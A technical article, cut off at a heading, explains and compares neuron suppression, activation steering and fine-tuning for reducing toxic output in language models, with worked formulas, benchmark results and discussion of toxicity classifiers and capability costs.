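# Reducing toxic output by suppressing neurons, steering representations or fine-tuning: effects on the rest of a language model's behaviour

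## Three places to intervene in a language model, and how the results are scored

Detoxification means changing a language model so that its output is less toxic (less insulting, hateful, threatening or obscene). Language models learn from web text, some of it abusive, and they can reproduce the abuse even when nobody asks for it. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, sentence openings that a classifier had rated non-toxic. Each model continued every opening 25 times, and 44% to 60% of the openings, depending on the model, led to at least one toxic continuation.

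Three families of methods change the model itself after its initial training. Neuron suppression reduces the output of individual neurons. Activation steering shifts the model's internal representations while it generates text. Fine-tuning trains the weights further on examples of better behaviour. All three can lower toxicity scores, but they differ in their side effects, partly because they act at different points in the model's computation.

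### Inside one layer

Most language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which in Mistral-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part (also called the MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

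Most of the dispute about detoxification concerns the feed-forward part. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, write it as a sum:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(k_i\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one token, and $i$ indexes the neurons. The vector $k_i$ is a set of fixed weights, and its product with $x$ measures how well the current token matches what the neuron responds to. The function $\sigma$ lets large positive matches through and flattens negative ones to about zero. The result, $m_i$, is the neuron's activation, a single number recomputed at every token. The value vector $v_i$ is fixed, so the neuron can only move the residual stream along one line, and the activation determines how far. Mistral-7B has 14,336 such neurons in each of 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total. Llama, Gemma and Mistral models compute the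 activation with an extra multiplication, called a gate, but the layer's output is still a sum of activations times value vectors.

### What each intervention adds or removes

Neuron suppression multiplies the activations of chosen neurons by factors $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1. The layer's output changes by

$$-\sum_i (1-\alpha_i)\,m_i\,v_i .$$

The change is proportional to the neuron's activation, so suppressing a neuron whose activation is zero has no effect, whatever the factor.

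Activation steering in its simplest form subtracts a steering vector $s$, a direction that separates toxic from non-toxic text. This vector is often the average residual stream on toxic text minus the average on non-toxic text. The change is $-c\,s$, where $c$ is the chosen strength, and is the same for each token it is applied to. Yang and colleagues steer this way at the last layer, using a direction from a linear classifier trained on toxic and non-toxic comments. However, one steering baseline in *CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) acts only on the last token of the prompt and on each token the model generates, and conditional steering acts only where a test calls for it.

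Fine-tuning changes the weights that compute the activations. Because $k_i$ is different, the same $x$ produces a different $m_i$. The attention weights can change too, which changes the $x$ that reaches the layer. These changes depend on the training examples and the optimiser, so no formula gives them in advance. The value vectors could also change, but Yang and colleagues found that their directions barely moved after DPO, a form of fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (cosine similarity 0.99, where 1 means the same direction).

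A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Its residual stream has two coordinates, one for how strongly it promotes an insult as the next word and one for all ordinary content. The function $\sigma$ keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The toxic token is the last word of "You are such a", with the vector (2, 1). The harmless token is the last word of "She put the kettle on the", with the vector (0, 2). The layer has an insult neuron, with $k=(1,0)$ and $v=(2,1)$, and a content neuron, with $k=(0,1)$ and $v=(0,1)$. The insult neuron also writes a little ordinary content, as real neurons tend to do.

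At the toxic token, the insult neuron has activation 2 and the content neuron has activation 1, so the residual stream after the layer is (2, 1) + 2·(2, 1) + 1·(0, 1) = (6, 4). At the harmless token, the insult neuron has activation 0 and the content neuron has activation 2, so the residual stream after the layer is (0, 4). We set every intervention to halve the insult coordinate at the toxic token, from 6 to 3.

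| Intervention | Toxic token | Harmless token |
|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Insult neuron scaled to a quarter | (3, 2.5) | (0, 4) |
| Steering vector (6, 0) subtracted at half strength | (3, 4) | (−3, 4) |
| Fine-tuning, outcome A | (3, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Fine-tuning, outcome B | (3, 4) | (0, 5) |

Suppression doesn't change the harmless token, but it removes some ordinary content from the toxic one because the insult neuron carried both insult and ordinary content. Steering removes the insult and leaves the ordinary content in place, because the difference between the two tokens happens to contain only insult, (6, 4) − (0, 4) = (6, 0). But it also subtracts the same 3 from a token that had no insult in it, so later layers receive a value that may never have occurred in training.

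The two fine-tuning rows come from different weights. In both outcomes the insult neuron's $k$ has become (0.5, −0.5). The content neuron's $k$ has become (0.75, 1) in outcome A and (0.5, 1.5) in outcome B. A and B give the same result at the toxic token, so training only on toxic tokens would not favour either one. Only examples like the kettle sentence would rule B out. Fine-tuning can therefore be the most precise of the three interventions or an imprecise one, depending on which behaviour the training data constrain.

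The toy example makes suppression look better than it is, because its insult neuron has zero activation on harmless text. Suppose instead that the harmless token names a part of the body in a doctor's note and has the vector (1, 2). The insult neuron now has activation 1, and the same suppression moves the residual stream from (3, 5) to (1.5, 4.25). A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and suppressing it affects how the model handles all of them.

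### Editing activations and editing weights

These methods differ more clearly in how much they can change than in whether they edit activations or weights. Suppression sets one number per neuron, simple steering sets one vector, and fine-tuning can potentially change every weight. Some activation edits can also be written into the model's parameters. AurA, the suppression method in *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024), scales neurons by fixed factors. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues point out that multiplying the matching rows of the weight matrix and the matching biases by the same factors has an identical effect. Wu and colleagues fold their factors into the matrix that holds the value vectors, replacing each $v_i$ with $\alpha_i v_i$. Both edits produce an ordinary model file that runs at the original speed. Subtracting a fixed steering vector at every token likewise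 amounts to adding a constant bias.

Papers define "neuron" differently, so their counts of "toxic neurons" are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues scale $m_i$ itself, as in the formula above. AurA scales before the non-linearity. In gated models, it treats the two quantities that are multiplied to form $m_i$ as separate neurons, so halving both cuts the activation to roughly a quarter. It also counts the coordinates of the layer's output as neurons.

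### RealToxicityPrompts

The standard toxicity test is still the one Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, so that many would be toxic, and cut each one in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long, is the prompt. After cleaning, the set has 21,744 toxic prompts (those scoring above 0.5) and 77,272 non-toxic ones. A model continues each prompt 25 times, for at most 20 tokens, and the classifier scores the continuations.

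Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.88 on toxic prompts and 0.48 on non-toxic ones.

Both figures describe the worst of 25 continuations, so they don't measure how often a user would meet toxic text. If each continuation had an independent 5% chance of being toxic, 72% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation; at a 1% chance, 22% still would. The share of prompts is also not proportional to the chance per continuation, so a fall from 72% to 36% of prompts would mean that the chance had dropped nearly threefold, from 5% to about 1.8%.

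Later studies use the prompts differently. Suau and colleagues sample 5,000 prompts and Wu and colleagues 600, and both report the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25. Their results for the unmodified Llama-2-7B are similar, at 37.9% and 37.3% respectively. Yang and colleagues use 1,199 prompts selected for drawing out extreme toxicity, let the model produce only its most probable continuation, and report the average classifier score, which is 0.496 for Llama-3.1-8B. This score is not comparable with the two percentages because it measures the average toxicity of single continuations.

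### Toxicity classifiers

The toxicity scores above all depend on the classifier. Perspective API defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion, and it was trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. Its score is the probability that a text is toxic, not a measure of how toxic the text is. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) explains that a text scoring 0.7 is therefore more likely to be toxic than one scoring 0.5, but its toxicity is not necessarily more severe.

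The best-known weakness of toxicity classifiers such as Perspective is their reliance on swear words. Gehman and colleagues name this as one reason they overrate the toxicity of text in African American English and of harmless sentences that mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man". It also means that a detoxified model may score better than it deserves if it drops the profanity but keeps the contempt. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) built a benchmark around toxic language that had escaped detection and found Perspective weak on several of its categories. The scores do depend on more than swear words, however. When Gehman and colleagues barred GPT-2 from producing any word on a list of profanities and slurs, its toxicity probability fell only from 0.88 to 0.81 on toxic prompts and from 0.48 to 0.43 on the others.

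Perspective is also less reliable on machine-written text than on the human comments it learned from. Gehman and colleagues rated text themselves and agreed with the classifier on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 GPT-2 outputs. The 20-token limit makes errors more likely because it leaves little context and can cut a word such as "assume" after three letters, which is enough to produce a false positive. Welbl and colleagues found that agreement with human raters tended to rise with longer continuations. The scores are still useful. *Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of chatbots, compared Perspective with human annotation and two other classifiers and found it imperfect but accurate enough for the study. Welbl and colleagues also found that methods that lowered the automatic score generally lowered human ratings of toxicity.

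Welbl and colleagues found that after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained. Some of this disagreement is expected, because false alarms make up a larger share of flagged texts as toxic output becomes rarer. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's output is toxic, 83% of the flagged texts are toxic. If a method reduces toxic output to 1%, that share falls to 31%. Small differences between two methods that both score near zero may therefore reflect little more than how often the classifier wrongly flags each one's harmless output.

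The share of text flagged as toxic can vary widely between classifiers. When Suau and colleagues ran eight on the same text, it ranged from 6.0% to 87.8%, with Perspective at 55.7%. Part of the spread comes from differing definitions, since several of the eight learned to detect hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity. The one closest to Perspective, a RoBERTa model, flagged 41.2%, and its agreement with Perspective was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suau and colleagues adopted the RoBERTa model because Google could change Perspective without notice, and Wu and colleagues also use it.

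This choice introduces a circularity that neither paper removes. The RoBERTa classifier was trained on Jigsaw's collections of comments, and AurA finds its neurons with example sentences from a Jigsaw collection. The overlap is closer in the work of Wu and colleagues, who use the same classifier to pick the toxic examples that shape their intervention and to score the outcome, though on separate prompts. In both cases the intervention and the scoring depend on the same notion of toxicity, so they miss the same cases. Welbl and colleagues avoided the problem in one of their methods by filtering output with a separate classifier and keeping Perspective for the scoring.

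Perspective API will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers will then have to switch to another tool, and they will not be able to exactly rerun older evaluations that used Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the field's de facto standard and document how heavily research had come to depend on this single proprietary tool.

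### Perplexity and capability scores

A low toxicity score alone doesn't show that an intervention worked, because a model that produces gibberish would also score low. In an extreme case from a related problem, Wu and colleagues used AurA's scaling rule to reduce compliance with harmful requests in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The share of successful requests fell from 14% to zero, but the model's average score on ability tests also fell, from 68.9 to 12.3.

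The usual check on fluency is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_N$ it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 6 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Suau and colleagues compute it on a fixed set of Wikipedia text, where the unmodified Mistral-7B scores 6.24. Yang and colleagues report the logarithm of perplexity instead, which makes changes look small. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the log perplexity from 1.94 to 2.72 and DPO raised it to 2.69. Both methods therefore raised perplexity itself from about 7 to about 15.

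Perplexity on Wikipedia measures how well a model predicts existing encyclopedic text, not how well it writes after an angry prompt, so its writing can get worse while perplexity barely changes. AurA raised Wikipedia perplexity by at most 2 points on any of seven models, yet human raters found its continuations less coherent than the originals in 32% of comparisons and more coherent in 14%. The toy example suggests one reason. An encyclopedia contains few insults, so suppressing a neuron that responds mainly to insults has little effect there, while a vector subtracted at every token has its full effect. If so, Wikipedia perplexity is a less demanding test for suppression than for steering.

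Capability scores test whether the model can still do useful things. Wu and colleagues average scores from three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a set of reasoning tasks, and IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit. They use 540 to 570 items from each, which gives the average a standard error of about one point. Comparing two versions of a model on the same questions reduces this error somewhat, but a reported loss of a few tenths of a point is still hard to distinguish from no loss.

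Averages can also hide large changes on individual tests. AurA lowered Falcon-7B's mean score over five question-answering and common-sense tests by only 2.4 points. Among those tests, the score on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, fell by 15.5 points, while the score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to popular misconceptions, rose by 5.4. Part of the TriviaQA loss was an artefact of scoring. Answers had to match the expected answer exactly, and the modified model had become wordier, which is itself an unintended change in behaviour. For example, it answered "The Orioles come from Baltimore" where the expected answer was "Baltimore". When Suau and colleagues accepted answers that contained the original model's answer, the loss shrank to about 9 points, which is still large.

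Nearly every method also has a strength setting, and the one at which a paper reports its results, called the operating point, can determine which method looks better. Suau and colleagues report each adjustable method at its lowest toxicity among settings that raise perplexity by less than 2 points, so their results leave out what happens when perplexity rises further. Wu and colleagues report each steering method at the lowest toxicity it reached, with whatever capability remained at that setting, which tends to show the method where it does the most damage.

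## The case for suppressing neurons

Some neurons respond more strongly to toxic text than to other text. If the same neurons also help the model write toxic text, turning them down should make its output less toxic, without training the model or changing the rest of the network. Deciding how far to turn each neuron down has been difficult, because the earliest attempts either had little effect or broke the model.

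### Expert neurons and the attempt to silence them

In 2017, Radford and colleagues found neurons in a language model that tracked sentiment, and changing their activations made the model's text more positive or more negative. In 2022, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff extended the idea to any concept that a set of example sentences can define. They treated each neuron as a classifier, recording its highest response to each sentence and measuring how well that number separated sentences containing the concept from the rest. The neurons that separated them best are the concept's expert neurons. Holding these neurons at their average peak response to sentences containing the concept made the model bring it up, with little increase in perplexity. Suau and colleagues noted that setting the expert neurons to zero failed to remove a concept, but they published no measurements of this.

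Suau and colleagues measured the effect on toxicity in 2024, in the paper that introduced AurA. They call the zeroing method Det-zero, and its one setting is $k$, the number of top-ranked expert neurons to silence. On MPT-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the best $k$ lowered toxicity (the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25) from 33.3% to 29.0% and raised perplexity by only 0.06. When more than about 2,000 neurons were silenced, perplexity rose and toxicity started to rise as well.

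They think this happens because zeroing too many neurons disrupts the computation in the rest of the network. They therefore tried a milder version, Damp, which multiplies every chosen neuron's output by the same factor so that some of the signal remains. With a factor of 0.5, they could dampen about 4,000 neurons in MPT-7B before perplexity rose sharply. The best combination of factor and $k$ reduced toxicity 2.3-fold and raised perplexity by 0.92.

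Damping thousands of neurons could reduce toxicity simply by damaging the model. To check this, Suau and colleagues damped random sets of neurons in five separate runs. Perplexity got worse, but toxicity hardly changed. This is good evidence that the choice of neurons matters. It doesn't show that the chosen neurons are dedicated to toxicity, and whether such "toxic neurons" exist is disputed.

### How AurA sets the factor for each neuron

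Damp needs a search over two settings, the factor and $k$, and the best values differ between models. AurA needs neither, because it derives a separate factor for each neuron from how well that neuron separates toxic from non-toxic sentences. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw's collection of Wikipedia comments.
2. Run each sentence through the model and record every neuron's highest response to any token in it.
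3. For each neuron, compute the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of these responses. This is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence gets a higher response than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.
4. If the AUROC is above 0.5, multiply the neuron's response by $1-2(\mathrm{AUROC}-0.5)$ from then on, at every token of every text. Leave all other neurons alone.

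The 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences form a million pairs. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 responds more strongly to the toxic sentence in 800,000 of them, and its factor is

$$1-2(0.8-0.5)=0.4 .$$

The factor is twice the share of pairs that the neuron ranks in the wrong order. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.6 keeps 80% of its response, and one with 0.9 keeps 20%. Only a neuron with an AUROC of 1 would be silenced completely, and Suau and colleagues found none. The smallest factor in each model they plotted was roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9.

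The grading is essential. AurA counts every neuron above chance as an expert, which in MPT-7B is a far larger group than the best $k$ for Det-zero or Damp. When Suau and colleagues set this whole group to zero, perplexity rose from 5.98 to above 1,000, which means the model had stopped working. They report the same for a uniform factor, presumably one strong enough to reduce toxicity, since a factor of 1 changes nothing. AurA changes the same neurons, but it raised perplexity by only 0.34 while reducing toxicity 1.8-fold.

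A rough calculation suggests why. With samples of this size, the AUROC of a neuron unrelated to toxicity typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.014 in either direction, so about half of all such neurons would count as experts by chance. Zeroing them removes a large part of the network, whereas AurA multiplies the output of one with an AUROC of 0.514 by 0.97, which makes very little difference.

### Results on seven models

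Suau and colleagues tested AurA on seven base models with 1.5 to 40 billion parameters. In the table below, "zero-shot" is the change, in points, in the average score on the five common-sense and question-answering tests, given without worked examples. For each model, the Det-zero columns use the best $k$ that raises perplexity by no more than 2 points.

| Model | Toxicity, unmodified | Toxicity, Det-zero | Toxicity, AurA | Perplexity, Det-zero | Perplexity, AurA | Zero-shot, Det-zero | Zero-shot, AurA |
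|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 38.2% | 34.8% | 28.9% | −0.17 | −0.96 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 38.2% | 34.6% | 18.0% | −0.01 | +0.52 | +0.3 | −2.4 |
| Falcon-40B | 39.5% | 38.9% | 24.3% | −0.01 | +0.24 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| MPT-7B | 33.3% | 29.0% | 18.7% | +0.06 | +0.34 | +0.3 | −1.2 |
| MPT-30B | 39.2% | 34.1% | 24.0% | +0.06 | +0.26 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 37.9% | 13.1% | 21.8% | +1.94 | +1.98 | −4.0 | +0.2 |
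| Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 10.3% | 17.3% | +0.54 | +0.72 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

AurA reduced toxicity on all seven models, by factors ranging from 1.3 on GPT2-XL to 2.2 on Mistral-7B. Perplexity fell or rose by less than 0.6 on five of them, but Llama-2's rose by a third, from 5.98 to 7.96.

AurA did not always beat Det-zero, the cruder method. On Llama-2 and Mistral, which have a different feed-forward design from the other five models, a tuned Det-zero reduced toxicity considerably more than AurA did. On Llama-2, Det-zero also lowered the zero-shot test score by 4 points, a drop that AurA avoided. On Mistral, Det-zero gave lower toxicity and a smaller rise in perplexity than AurA, and lowered the test score by less than half a point. The strongest claim for AurA is therefore that it usefully reduces toxicity on every model without a search, not that its factors are the best possible.

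All seven models scored lower on TriviaQA, by at least 1.1 points, and higher on TruthfulQA, by at least 1.0. Falcon-7B was the most extreme case. These opposite shifts partly explain why the averages look stable. Scores on the other three tests never changed by more than 1.9 points.

Another benchmark and human ratings support the toxicity results. HONEST counts hurtful sentence completions, such as those containing words from a lexicon of derogatory terms. AurA reduced the HONEST score by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 on the seven models. The improvement was smaller than on RealToxicityPrompts, but it matters because the lexicon is separate from the Jigsaw comments used for both AurA's example sentences and the toxicity classifier. Five annotators also compared each pair of continuations, with 100 prompts per model. On average, they judged AurA's version less toxic in 35% of comparisons and the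 original less toxic in 14%, and saw no difference in the rest.

In an independent replication by Wu and colleagues, AurA with its original Jigsaw sentences reduced Llama-2-7B's toxicity from 37.3% to 21.7%, almost exactly the change that Suau and colleagues had reported.

The reduction is proportionally larger for non-toxic prompts. Falcon-7B's toxicity fell from 28.6% to 8.7% on these and from 73.7% to 52.2% on toxic prompts. Part of this gap comes from scoring each prompt by its most toxic continuation out of 25. If every continuation within each group had the same chance of being toxic, that chance would have fallen 3.7-fold for non-toxic prompts and 1.8-fold for toxic ones, so a real difference probably remains.

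AurA also did better than an older method, DExperts, on GPT2-XL. DExperts adjusts the main model's next-word probabilities using two additional GPT-2 models, one fine-tuned on hateful text and one on harmless text. It reduced toxicity from 38.2% to 32.1% but raised perplexity by 1.48. AurA reduced toxicity to 28.9% and lowered perplexity by 0.96, without running any extra models.

Suau and colleagues say the method works only if the example sentences include the kind of toxicity one wants to remove and the model has neurons that detect it. They left the attention layers out of their search. They speculate that intervening only when unwanted content appears would preserve more of the model's original abilities, but they did not test this.

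### Models that read images

In *SGM*, Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) applied AurA's rule to models that take an image and text together. They kept the formula but measured the peak response over image tokens as well as text tokens, and their examples were 2,163 pairs of toxic and non-toxic responses about images. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of harmful responses fell from 45.0% to 4.5%, averaged over two kinds of test image. "Harmful" is broader than "toxic" here, since the 13 test categories include fraud and financial advice. The total score on MM-VET, a test of general image understanding, changed by between −1.9 and +0.2 points across four models.

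Wang and colleagues also tried factors computed from text alone on the same model. The harmful rate on this set of 313 examples was 6%, the same as with factors computed from images and text. However, 161 of the 313 responses were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 for the image-and-text factors, and the model kept only 79% of its original MM-VET score, compared with 93%. The choice of example data can therefore greatly affect what else the model loses without changing the measured harmful rate.

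### CANS: weighing each neuron's effect against its cost

AurA's factor depends only on how a neuron responds when the model reads toxic text, not on how the neuron affects what the model writes. A neuron that detected insults and steered the reply towards calmer language would also have a high AUROC, so AurA would dampen it. The factor also doesn't account for the neuron's other functions, which can badly damage the model. In the test on harmful requests, AurA's rule destroyed most of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's abilities.

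CANS, which Wu and colleagues published in October 2026, addresses both problems. The name stands for Capability-Preserving Neuron Steering, though the method scales individual neurons and uses no steering vector. It estimates how much each feed-forward neuron affects the probability of toxic words and how much it affects ordinary output, then uses the ratio of the two to set a scaling factor $\alpha_i$ for that neuron. The factor can be above 1, so CANS turns some neurons up and others down. The derivation below uses the change in the factor, $\delta_i=\alpha_i-1$, which is zero for an unmodified neuron and −0.4 for one multiplied by 0.6.

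#### The effect on toxic words

Wu and colleagues first have the unmodified model continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, 25 times each, and keep 500 continuations that a classifier rates as toxic. A second language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, marks the toxic words in each continuation. In "man was a complete idiot", for example, it marks "complete idiot". The quantity to increase, $P$, is the negative of the average log-probability that the model assigns to the marked words, so $P$ rises when those words become less likely.

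The gradient $g_i$ is the rate at which $P$ changes as the factor on neuron $i$ moves away from 1. By the chain rule, it is

$$g_i=\frac{\partial P}{\partial \alpha_i}=\sum_t m_{i,t}\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial m_{i,t}},$$

averaged over the 500 examples, where $m_{i,t}$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$. Each term multiplies how active the neuron is by how sensitive the marked words are to it. A neuron that is silent throughout gets a gradient of zero. If $g_i$ is negative, turning the neuron down makes the toxic words less likely. For small changes, the total benefit is approximately the sum of the separate effects, $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$.

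#### The cost to ordinary output

The cost is the change in what the model writes after ordinary text. Wu and colleagues take passages from Wikipedia, cut to at most 128 tokens, and let the unmodified model write four continuations of each. They measure the change by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the original and the modified model:

$$K=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{p_\alpha(y)} .$$

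Here $p(y)$ is the original model's probability for a continuation $y$, and $p_\alpha(y)$ is the modified model's. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Suppose there are only two possible continuations and the original model gives each a probability of 50%. If the modified model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.020. If it gives them 70% and 30%, the shift is twice as large and the divergence is 0.087, roughly four times as large.

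This pattern holds in general for small changes. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't go below zero, so the unmodified model sits at the bottom of a curve. Near the bottom, the slope is zero and the divergence grows with the square of the change:

$$K\approx\tfrac12\sum_i F_i\,\delta_i^2,\qquad F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\alpha(y)}{\partial\alpha_i}\right)^{2}\right].$$

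The Fisher term $F_i$ is the steepness of the curve for neuron $i$. It is the squared rate at which a continuation's log-probability changes with the neuron's factor, averaged over the original model's own continuations. Squaring stops increases for some continuations from cancelling decreases for others. Ordinary writing depends on neurons with a high $F_i$.

Some neurons have an estimated $F_i$ close to zero, so the method would change them enormously if $F_i$ were the only penalty for doing so. Wu and colleagues prevent this by adding the same constant $\lambda$ to every neuron's penalty, which becomes $c_i=F_i+\lambda$. They set $\lambda$ to the median of all the $F_i$, so every neuron's penalty is at least half the median penalty.

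#### The best set of factors

The problem is now to obtain the largest benefit, $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, while keeping the total cost, $\tfrac12\sum_i c_i\delta_i^2$, within a budget $\epsilon$. A slightly larger change to neuron $i$ adds benefit at the rate $g_i$ and cost at the rate $c_i\delta_i$. In the best solution, the ratio of these two rates must be the same for every neuron. If it were higher for one neuron than for another, moving some of the budget to the first would increase the benefit at no extra cost. So $c_i\delta_i$ must be proportional to $g_i$, which means

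$$\delta_i=s\,\frac{g_i}{c_i}$$

for some number $s$ that is the same for all neurons. Putting this into the cost and setting the total equal to the budget gives $\tfrac12 s^2\sum_k g_k^2/c_k=\epsilon$. Solving for $s$ completes the formula:

$$\alpha_i=1+\sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{\sum_k g_k^2/c_k}}\;\frac{g_i}{c_i}.$$

The square root only sets the overall strength. Each neuron's share of the change is its effect on toxic words divided by how much changing it disrupts ordinary output.

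For example, suppose two neurons both have a gradient of −1, their costs are 1 and 4, and the budget is 0.1. The sum under the root is 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, so $s$ is $\sqrt{0.2/1.25}=0.4$. The first neuron changes by −0.4 and gets a factor of 0.6. The second has four times the cost, so it changes by a quarter as much, −0.1, and gets a factor of 0.9. The total benefit is 0.5. Equal changes using the same budget would scale both neurons to 0.8, for a benefit of 0.4.

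Because the solution is a formula, CANS needs no training loop. One backward pass per example gives the gradients for all neurons, and the same gradients and costs can be reused for any budget. On Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, CANS lowered toxicity from 19.2% to 1.0% with no drop in average capability. Uniformly scaling the 8,000 neurons with the strongest gradients lowered toxicity to 4.3% and average capability by 1.7 points, which suggests that the cost term helps.

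### Where the approximations may fail

The formula is valid only for small changes, but strong settings produce larger ones. In the toxicity experiments on Qwen3-4B, the formula gave a change of 42 in one neuron's factor at the largest budget. Wu and colleagues therefore limit all factors for toxicity to between 0.25 and 1.75. At most 0.35% of neurons reach these limits in any of the settings they show.

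They also acknowledge that their estimate of the damage from suppressing neurons ignores interactions between them. The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of neurons, which would be about 124 billion entries for Llama-2-7B's 352,000 neurons. CANS uses only the diagonal entries, which pair each neuron with itself, so it can underestimate the damage when neurons share a function. If two neurons have identical effects on ordinary text, turning both down by the same amount does twice the damage that the diagonal predicts. With ten such neurons, the damage is ten times the prediction.

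The approximation was fairly accurate in Wu and colleagues' tests. When they halved the activations of 8,000 neurons at a time, almost all the predicted changes, for both benefit and harm, were within 20% of the measured ones. However, CANS changes all the neurons at once, so interactions between neurons could matter far more than they did in these tests.

Wu and colleagues describe the divergence as a proxy for ability and not a guarantee, though they found that interventions with a higher divergence tended to lower capability scores more. The choice of ordinary text doesn't seem to be critical, since estimating the side effects from instruction-following prompts instead of Wikipedia gave comparable results.

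The other limit they acknowledge is CANS's reliance on marked words. These words are a very good stand-in for toxicity expressed in identifiable insults. Across a range of interventions, the change in their log-probability accounted for 97.8% of the variation in toxicity. Marked words are much less suited to contempt expressed in ordinary language, because when a toxic continuation contains no clearly toxic phrase, the annotating model still has to mark some meaningful fragment. CANS then reduces the probability of words that may be harmless elsewhere. Wu and colleagues expect a single marked phrase to be an incomplete signal for more complex behaviours. Their results on false answers are mixed. Raising the probability of marked correct answers reduced the rate of false ones from 17.75% to 0.75% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 32.5% to 29.75% on Qwen3-4B.

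## The case for steering representations

AurA and CANS adjust neurons one at a time, so they depend on individual neurons having a clear link to toxicity. Steering instead uses a direction in the residual stream, which combines many coordinates. This combination may have a much clearer link to toxicity, and the link can be strong even if no single coordinate has a strong one.

A direction can capture a difference that is too small in any one neuron to justify editing that neuron. Suppose, as an invented example, that toxic text raises each of 100 coordinates by 0.3 standard deviations. Each coordinate alone has an AUROC of only 0.58, so AurA would scale it to 83% of its value. If the coordinates vary independently, their average sum is 3 standard deviations higher on toxic text than on non-toxic text, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. Real coordinates don't vary independently, so the gain is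 usually smaller.

### The difference-of-means vector

The usual steering vector, the difference between the average representations of toxic and non-toxic examples, can point either way. Here it points towards non-toxic text, and $\lambda$ is the strength:

$$v=\mu_{\text{non-toxic}}-\mu_{\text{toxic}},\qquad x\;\rightarrow\;x+\lambda v .$$

Each coordinate moves in proportion to how much its average differs between the two sets of examples, so coordinates unrelated to toxicity barely change. The method needs no training, and a few hundred sentences are enough to estimate the averages.

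The user still has to choose a layer, a token position and a strength. Most early methods find the layer by trying several. For the position, they record the representation at the last token of each example, which can draw on all the tokens before it. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues averaged over all tokens instead and found this more robust (*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, 2024). The strength is harder to choose because activations differ in size between models and layers, so a setting that works for one can be far too weak or too strong for another. When Rodríguez and colleagues tuned an early method called ITI to reduce toxicity, the best strength was 8 on Gemma-2-2B and 3 on Llama-3-8B. When they applied it to a different part of the layer and tuned it for truthful answers, the best strength was 2 on both models.

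### Early methods

The simplest version is ActAdd (activation addition), which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023. It computes the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Two prompts always differ in more than the quality of interest, and the vector includes these accidental differences. CAA (contrastive activation addition), which Rimsky and colleagues introduced later that year, averages the difference over a dataset of pairs. If the accidental differences are unrelated from pair to pair, averaging 100 pairs makes them ten times smaller.

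Kenneth Li and colleagues published inference-time intervention (ITI) in 2023 as a way to make answers more truthful. It shifts the activations of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention component. One version shifts them along the difference of means between the two sets of examples. The other trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets and shifts activations perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The two directions can differ when some coordinates are noisy, because a classifier tends to give those coordinates less weight and a difference of means does not.

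Yu Li and colleagues designed DeStein (2024) specifically to reduce toxicity. It derives steering vectors from matched pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts and adds them to the activations of individual attention heads. The shift is larger at heads where a linear classifier separates the two kinds of text more accurately.

### Linear-AcT: fitting a map instead of a shift

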